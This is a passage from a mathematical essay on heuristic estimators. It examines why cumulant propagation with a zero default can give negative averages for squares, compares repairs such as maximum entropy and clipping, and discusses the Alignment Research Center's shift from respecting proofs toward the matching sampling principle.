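Fitting each variable separately also breaks linearity. Let $u'$ be an independent copy of $u$. Adding their fourth cumulants gives $u-u'$ a fourth cumulant of $12+12=24$, but the gamma formula gives 0 because the third cumulant of $u-u'$ is zero. The average of $(u-u')^4$ is then 36 by addition and 12 by the gamma formula. Using a single joint distribution for all the nodes would avoid this inconsistency, but outside the Gaussian case, suitable families of joint distributions are hard to find and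 to update.

Bronstein and Koeppl also describe entropic matching, which starts from a family of distributions and derives the statistics to track. Maximum entropy does the reverse, deriving the family from the statistics. For Gaussians, the statistics derived by entropic matching are equivalent to the means and covariances, so the method again gives covariance propagation.

Even a closure based on a good family is not generally guaranteed to be accurate. According to Kuehn's review, closures often work very well in practice, but there are no completely general results on how well. Kuehn conjectures that, for systems that change over time, this is because a formula for the higher moments can be reliable only if those moments settle quickly to values fixed by the lower ones, and such a formula usually holds only for part of the range of possible states.

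Tests by Su and Wang illustrate the trade-off. They reconstructed a density with three sharp peaks from its first 20 moments, then from its first 40. Maximum entropy gave a stable, positive density but blurred the peaks. They also modelled a particle that random forces push between two wells. With the cumulants above order 10 set to zero, the estimated density soon developed false ripples and a negative region, and higher truncation orders made the calculation diverge. Their own closure rescales the variable to lie roughly between $-1$ and 1 and replaces its powers with Chebyshev polynomials, whose averages stay bounded. It then extends the sequence of averages by fitting a sum of decaying exponentials. The result closely matched the exact density, but the method used 30 moments and does not guarantee that the estimated averages of squares are non-negative.

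### The permanent as a hard test

The permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix $A$ is a demanding test because it has a short proof of non-negativity but no known fast algorithm. It adds up one term, $\prod_iA_{i\sigma(i)}$, for each permutation $\sigma$ of the $n$ indices. To see that the total cannot be negative, write each entry as an inner product, $A_{ij}=v^i\cdot v^j$, and let $T_\sigma$ be the tensor product $v^{\sigma(1)}\otimes\cdots\otimes v^{\sigma(n)}$. The inner product of $T_\sigma$ and $T_\tau$ is the permanent's term for the permutation $\tau\sigma^{-1}$, and each permutation arises from $n!$ such pairs, so

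$$\mathrm{perm}(A)=\frac1{n!}\,\Bigl|\sum_\sigma T_\sigma\Bigr|^2.$$

In the earlier three-by-three example, whose permanent is 1.5, the two negative terms come from the three-cycles, the permutations that move all three indices. Adding the diagonal term to them makes the partial sum positive, but the same repair can fail for larger matrices. For $n$ unit vectors spread evenly over a half-circle, $A_{ij}=\cos(\pi(i-j)/n)$ and the permanent is $n!/2^{n-1}$. The case $n=3$ is the earlier example with one vector reversed. At $n=8$ the permanent is 315. The diagonal term is 1, and the two permutations that shift every index by one place, in either direction, contribute $-0.531$ each, so the three terms sum to about $-0.06$.

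Christiano and colleagues have a better estimator for cases like this, where the listed permutations commute. They treat each term as a correlation between two random variables and complete the missing correlations by maximum entropy. The eight cyclic shifts can be represented by eight variables in a ring, with a correlation of $-0.531$ between neighbours. The completion then gives about 0.31 for the sum over all eight shifts. This value is possible, but the true sum of those eight terms, 0.0625, is closer to $-0.06$. We can't infer much about the permanent from either number, because the other 40,312 permutations contribute almost all of it. Christiano and colleagues do not know how to extend the method to permutations that do not commute. Treating all permutations the same way would require a matrix with $n!$ rows.

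The same sums arise in cumulant propagation. If $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $A$, then $E[(X_1\cdots X_n)^2]$ is the sum for the permanent with each term multiplied by $2^{\,n-\text{cycles}}$, where an index that stays in place counts as a cycle. (The paper gives the exponent as the number of cycles, which would make $E[X_1^2]$ twice the variance.) For $n=2$ this gives the correct $A_{11}A_{22}+2A_{12}^2$. In the three-by-three example, the three-cycles now contribute $-1$ and the total is again 1.5. If an argument includes only the three-cycle terms, the estimator gives a negative average for a square.

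Another idea is to fit an estimator to many examples. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for estimators whose errors are uncorrelated with a few simple predictors over a known distribution of problems. For the permanent, linear regression on three predictors achieves this, but the fitted formula sometimes gives a negative estimate for a matrix whose entries are all positive. A natural estimator built from the same predictors avoids that mistake, but its errors are correlated with the predictors. For the average product of jointly Gaussian variables, the paper proves that computing a linear estimator with the desired property is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The paper concludes that this approach is unlikely to yield a good general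 estimator.

### Comparison of the repairs

In the table, $n$ is the number of variables, and an estimator counts as linear if it is linear for a fixed set of arguments.

| Repair | Linear? | Are squares non-negative? | Keeps known values? | Uses tracked information? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-cumulant default) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None beyond the estimate |
| Clipping | No | Only those it clips | Yes, if they are valid | Not once it clips | Negligible |
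| Projection of a covariance matrix | Yes | For weighted sums | No | Yes | About $10n^3$ operations |
| Nearest valid matrix with known entries fixed | Yes | For weighted sums | Yes, if a solution exists | Yes | About $10n^3$ operations per round |
| Maximum entropy, covariances on a tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proportional to $n$ for each weighted sum |
| Maximum entropy, other lists of covariances | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a solution exists | Yes | Polynomial, but can exceed that of tracking every pair |
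| Maximum entropy, higher cumulants | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a solution exists | Yes | Often no solution; no fast general method known |
| Semidefinite programming, with one solution for all quantities | Yes | Up to the chosen degree | Yes, if a solution exists | Yes | A matrix with $\binom{n+d}{d}$ rows |
| Gaussian from the start, with every covariance | Yes | Yes | Means and covariances only | Nothing above order two | That of covariance propagation |
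| Non-Gaussian family fitted to each variable | No | For each variable alone | Yes, if the family can match them | Yes | Small for each variable |

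## What invalid outputs show about the zero-cumulant default

Every repair in the table above gives something up. Christiano and colleagues trace the trouble back to the zeros themselves, in an argument with four steps:

1. The statement that a square is never negative has a very short proof.
2. A reasonable estimator should respect such proofs. Once it has received the proof, no other argument should push its estimate below zero.
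3. Cumulant propagation has the other five properties they want in an estimator, but it often gives squares a negative average.
4. Setting unknown cumulants to zero is therefore not the right way to extend the presumption of independence to larger groups of variables.

In an arithmetic circuit, the cumulants of the inputs and the rules for sums are exact, and so are the rules for products if the estimator keeps every term. A negative estimate for a square can therefore come only from terms that the estimator set to zero, in the last step or earlier.

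A default can be wrong but still reasonable. The presumption of independence gives a badly wrong count of consecutive integers that are both prime, and Christiano and colleagues accept this because the estimate changes as soon as someone points out that one of the two numbers is even. The zero default is harder to defend in the example with two covariances of 0.9, because the tracked values already confine the missing covariance to between 0.62 and 1, which rules out zero without any new fact about the circuit.

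The argument also depends on the proof being short. Cumulant propagation does respect proofs in the literal sense, because for any finite arithmetic circuit, a long enough list of cumulants makes the final estimate exact, and adding more cumulants cannot then change it. But that list can be far longer than the proof. A circuit with 1,000 nodes has about 42 billion distinct fourth-order cumulants, while the proof that a square is non-negative takes one line. Christiano and colleagues want an argument analogous to the proof, which presumably rules out one that is exponentially longer.

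An estimator can also break the requirement without producing a negative square. Dense tracking at order two never produces an impossible covariance matrix, but it still breaks the requirement on the two separate gates for $z_1z_2$.

### Whether an estimator should respect proofs

Christiano and colleagues defend the requirement again in their 2024 paper on iterated expectations. They describe a heuristic estimator as a generalisation of a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a proof establishes a statement. If an argument proves that a quantity lies between two bounds, the estimate should too. Otherwise an estimator could be given a complete proof and still return an answer that the proof rules out.

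Respecting proofs is easy if an estimator has no other requirement to meet. Christiano and colleagues describe an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. It never leaves the proven range, but they call it "extremely unreasonable". Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint estimate is then $\tfrac12$ for each of $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. These four quantities always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2, so the midpoint rule is not linear. Cumulant propagation is linear but does not respect proofs, and it is difficult to find an estimator that has both properties.

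One can also reject the requirement and judge an estimator by its error for a given amount of computation. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes such a standard, called the matching sampling principle. If a network's output has variance $V$ over random inputs, an estimator allowed to run for about as long as the network takes on $N$ inputs should have a squared error of at most $V/N$, which is the average squared error of sampling with $N$ inputs.

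The estimator may also use an explanation of the network's structure, about as long as the network's list of parameters. Such an explanation could contain the answer, so the standard gives the network a second input, the context, and averages the error over random contexts that aren't known when the explanation is written.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the idea is that the estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure rather than generalising from examples. Suppose a simple argument gives 0 as an estimate of the average output, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Without a structural reason to expect the same elsewhere, it should return $100/2^n$, whereas sampling would return 1.

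This standard doesn't restrict the sign or range of an estimate, so an impossible answer can meet it. For the variable $q=u^2-su-1$, the order-three estimate of the average of $q^2$ was $-6$, and the true value is 6. In terms of the original Gaussian input $z$, $q=\tfrac12(z^4-6z^2+3)$, so $q^2$ has a variance of 22,968. Estimating this average from $N$ sampled inputs therefore has an expected squared error of $22{,}968/N$.

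| Estimate of the average of $q^2$ | Squared error | Random inputs needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −6, tracking to order three | 144 | About 160 |
| 0, after clipping | 36 | About 640 |
| 10, tracking to order two | 16 | About 1,440 |

The estimate $-6$ is poor by the sampling standard, but acceptable for a budget of up to 159 inputs. Sampling could never produce a negative estimate, because an average of squares is never negative.

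For probabilities, we can calculate when a negative estimate is accurate enough. If an event has probability $p$, a negative estimate has a squared error above $p^2$, and the standard allows at most $p(1-p)/N$. Both can hold only if $p<1/(N+1)$. In other words, a negative estimate can pass only for an event so rare that, on average, fewer than one of the $N$ samples would show it. With 10,000 samples and a true probability of one in a million, for instance, an estimate of −0.000008 would pass. (This applies the standard to a single network and context. Because the actual standard averages over contexts, a few estimates could be worse.)

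The two standards therefore overlap. If the true value is at least zero and the error is at most $e$, the estimate can be at most $e$ below zero. So if an estimator remains as accurate as sampling as its budget grows, its negative estimates must get closer to zero, at least on average. Respecting proofs is a stricter standard because it applies to every case.

Computation time is another reason to hesitate. Neyman's theorem, from the previous section, is a good reason to weaken the requirement, as ARC did when it settled for a separate proof for each input $x$, but it gives little reason to accept a negative estimate for the one expression a proof is about.

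The right standard depends on the estimator's purpose. A slightly negative probability is at worst a nuisance to someone who wants a fast approximation to a network's average output. But Christiano and colleagues wanted to formalise how mathematicians revise a best guess as they consider new arguments, and for that purpose ignoring a one-line proof is a serious fault.

### Whether the choice of cumulants is to blame

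A defender of the default could reply that the estimator tracked the wrong cumulants. In the example with covariances of 0.9, also tracking the covariance of $X$ and $Z$ changes the estimated variance of $X-2Y+Z$ from $-1.2$ to the correct 0.42. Christiano and colleagues partly agree, since they regard missing covariances as the milder problem.

One could also remove known covariances from the list. Without the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, the estimate becomes $6-3.6=2.4$, and without either known covariance it becomes 6. Both values are possible, but they are further from 0.42 than $-1.2$ is. There is also no reason to drop the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ rather than that of $Y$ and $Z$. If the estimator dropped a covariance only where it caused a conflict, it would use 0.9 when estimating the average of $(X-Y)^2$ and 0 when estimating that of $(X-2Y+Z)^2$, so it would no longer be linear.

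Christiano and colleagues reject this remedy because, as they argued with the $ABCD$ example, a known covariance is still a good reason to change an estimate, even if using it leads to an absurd result elsewhere.

Dense tracking at order three is a stronger reply, because the choice of which cumulants to track cannot explain the failure. The estimator was given the exact value of every cumulant of $u$ up to order three and still estimated the average of $q^2$ as $-6$. The only remaining objection is that it should have stopped at order two or gone on to order four. Stopping at order two means ignoring an exact third cumulant that is available, which is the remedy that Christiano and colleagues reject. Going on to order four fixes the estimate for $q$, but the estimator then gives a negative average square for the cubic polynomial $r$.

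The examples may be unfair, since someone chose the lists to get a bad result. Christiano and colleagues agree that even a good estimator can give a bad estimate if someone chooses the arguments for that purpose. If a sum has 500 terms of $+1$ and 500 of $-1$, and the arguments include the values of only the positive terms, the estimate should be 500, although the total is 0.

They also show that proven bounds do not prevent this. For example, suppose the $x$-th term of an infinite series is $\pm x^{-2/3}$, with signs that look random, and we want to estimate the highest level to which the running total keeps returning, cut off at $-1$ and 1. Before any terms are revealed, their total has an estimated value of 0 and a variance of about 3.6. If someone reveals negative terms that add up to less than $-100$, the unseen terms are very unlikely to make up the difference, so the estimate should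 be close to $-1$. Revealing enough positive terms to bring the sum above 100 then moves the estimate close to 1. Since the sizes $x^{-2/3}$ add up to infinity, this alternation can continue forever. The estimates then never settle, even though each one stays within the proven range.

An estimator that respects proofs can therefore still be inaccurate, as long as its estimate stays within the proven bounds. But the requirement, as stated, must hold whatever other arguments the estimator receives, so even a badly chosen list of arguments must not lead to a negative estimate of a quantity proved to be nonnegative.

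These objections narrow the conclusion without overturning it. Zero is a good approximation to the omitted cumulants in wide random networks, where they are small, but this does not hold for all networks. *Competing with sampling* considers networks with one very wide hidden layer, random weights into that layer and the worst possible weights out of it. It says cumulant propagation is unlikely to work there, because the largest cumulants may be of high order. Zero is therefore a poor general guess for unknown cumulants by the sampling standard as well.

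### What a negative estimate proves

A negative estimate for the average of a square gives a lower bound on the total contribution of the terms the estimator left out. The true average equals the estimate plus that contribution and cannot be negative, so the contribution must be at least the absolute value of the estimate.

The true variance of $X-2Y+Z$ is $-1.2+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$, so the missing covariance is at least 0.6. The true variance of $q$ is $-6+\kappa_4(u)$, so the missing fourth cumulant is at least 6. Using all the tracked values together sometimes gives a tighter bound than a single negative estimate.

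| Negative estimate | Omitted term | Bound from this estimate | Best bound from all tracked values | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2, variance of $X-2Y+Z$ | $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$ | At least 0.6 | At least 0.62 | 0.81 |
| −6, variance of $q$ | $\kappa_4(u)$ | At least 6 | At least 6 | 12 |
| −3, sixth moment of the uniform variable | $\kappa_6$ | At least 3 | At least 6.24 | 6.86 |
| −0.074, probability of three exclusive events together | $\kappa(A,B,C)$ | At least 0.074 | Exactly 0.074 | 0.074 |

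These bounds require every tracked value to be exact and only one term to be missing. If several terms are missing, the estimate limits only their combined contribution. In the chain of five variables with an estimated variance of $-2.2$, the estimator left out six covariances. The true variance of the alternating sum is

$$-2.2+2\,(c_{13}+c_{24}+c_{35}+c_{15}-c_{14}-c_{25}),$$

where $c_{jk}$ is the covariance of $y_j$ and $y_k$. The bracket must therefore be at least 1.1, and at least one of the six covariances must have a size of about 0.18 or more. The estimate does not reveal which one. In the circuit used earlier for this chain, $c_{13}$, $c_{24}$ and $c_{35}$ are all 0.81, and computing any two of them would raise the estimate to 1.04, close to the true 1.06.

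The ReLU neuron with a skewed input is even less informative. Its estimated second moment of $-0.0053$ omits infinitely many terms of the expansion. These terms must add up to at least 0.0053, and in fact add up to 0.0204, but no single cumulant has to be large. In a long calculation, the omitted contribution also includes the effects of every earlier truncation, so a negative variance at layer 20 may depend little on the cumulants at that layer.

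The bound is only a lower bound on the error. An estimate of $-1.2$ is off by at least 1.2, but it could be off by more.

A possible value does not show that the estimate is accurate. With the same three variables and the same missing covariance, the estimated variance of $X+Y+Z$ is $3+3.6=6.6$, and the true variance is 8.22. The error is 1.62, the same as for $X-2Y+Z$, because the missing covariance enters both sums with the same coefficient. This error makes the estimate negative for $X-2Y+Z$, whose true variance is smaller than 1.62, but leaves it positive for $X+Y+Z$. Requiring the variance of $X+Y+Z$ to be non-negative implies only that the missing covariance is at least $-3.3$, which rules nothing out, since a covariance between two variables of variance 1 can never be below $-1$.

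Finding no negative estimates is therefore little evidence of accuracy if the estimator cannot produce them. Dense tracking at order two, for example, never gives a negative variance, however inaccurate its estimates are.

### Later work on what estimators should satisfy

In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues keep respect for proofs as an ideal and add another: an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is $20\cdot4.5=90$. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. After proofs of all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. Each proof changes the estimate, but nobody could have predicted the direction.

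They propose two formal versions. Write $\mathbb G(Y\mid\Pi)$ for the estimate of $Y$ given a set of arguments $\Pi$. The first, iterated estimation, says that for any smaller set $\Pi'$ contained in $\Pi$,

$$\mathbb G\bigl(\mathbb G(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\bigr)=\mathbb G(Y\mid\Pi').$$

With only the arguments in $\Pi'$, the best guess at the later estimate is the current one. Ordinary conditional expectations obey the same rule, known as the law of iterated expectations. The other version, error orthogonality, says that no estimate already available should help to predict the error. Let $e$ be the error of the estimate of $Y$ given $\Pi$, and let $g$ be the estimate of any quantity $X$ from some or all of the same arguments. Then, for every $\Pi'$ contained in $\Pi$,

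$$\mathbb G(e\,g\mid\Pi')=0.$$

Negative estimates for squares violate the same idea, since anyone who knows the one-line proof that squares are nonnegative can predict the direction of the error. It is less clear whether the new properties would help find a better default. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation through a special case that returns its current estimate of the underlying quantity whenever it has to estimate one of its own later estimates. The 2024 paper leaves open whether any estimator that is linear and respects proofs could acquire the new properties through such special cases. If so, the properties would add nothing. They are also hard to use in a search for an estimator, because even the simplest equation they imply contains the estimator's own code.

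The paper therefore also tries a condition that one can check from outside, the one from the previous section about errors that are uncorrelated with a few predictors. A two-by-two matrix is enough to show how the fitted formula for permanents goes wrong. If the rows are $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the permanent is $ad+bc$. Let

$$R=\tfrac12(a+b)(c+d),\qquad C=\tfrac12(a+c)(b+d),\qquad S=a+b+c+d.$$

$R$ estimates the permanent from the row sums and $C$ from the column sums. If the entries are independent standard Gaussians, the formula in the 2024 paper reduces to

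$$R+C-\tfrac18S^2+\tfrac12.$$

The formula's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with $R$, $C$ and $S^2$. But if $a=3$ and the other entries are 0.1, then $R=C=0.31$ and $S=3.3$, and the formula gives about $-0.24$. The true permanent is 0.31, and it must be positive because it is a sum of products of positive numbers. The formula does not use the zero-cumulant default, and it minimises the average squared error among linear combinations of its predictors, yet it still contradicts this trivial proof. In 2024 the paper still counted such negative values as evidence against the approach.

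The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Research update* on the paper dates most of the work to 2023, and ARC's emphasis has changed since then. *Competing with sampling* says ARC previously had "no particular benchmark" for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. The matching sampling principle provides one, and it doesn't require estimates to respect proofs. ARC also reports progress by this measure on a problem related to its old test case, with a mechanistic algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating the permanent of a random matrix of $\pm1$s. Those matrices are not positive semidefinite in general, so there is no proof of non-negativity for the estimates to respect.

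The new principle also differs from proof checking in that the estimator need not be able to verify the explanation it receives. ARC's example is a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. A program that monitored the training could report this but could not give a short proof of it, so the estimator would have to accept the report without verifying it. Requiring verification would mean multiplying the allowed running time by the number of parameters, which ARC considers impractical.

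ARC's 2026 statements continue in this direction. Wu and colleagues judge cumulant propagation by its mean squared error for a given amount of computation, and ARC presents their results as an early step towards mechanistic estimates that outperform sampling. In *returning to arc*, the group's executive director describes its agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect and address misalignment. ARC no longer seems to work directly towards the ideal of respect for proofs, though it has not argued that the ideal was mistaken.

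No estimator is known to have all six properties. Christiano and colleagues knew of none in 2022, and in 2024 they still described a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm. The sampling-based work since then has had a different goal. One difficulty is that two of the six properties, the presumption of independence and the rule about irrelevant arguments, still have no formal statement, so any claim that an estimator has all six would rest partly on judgement.
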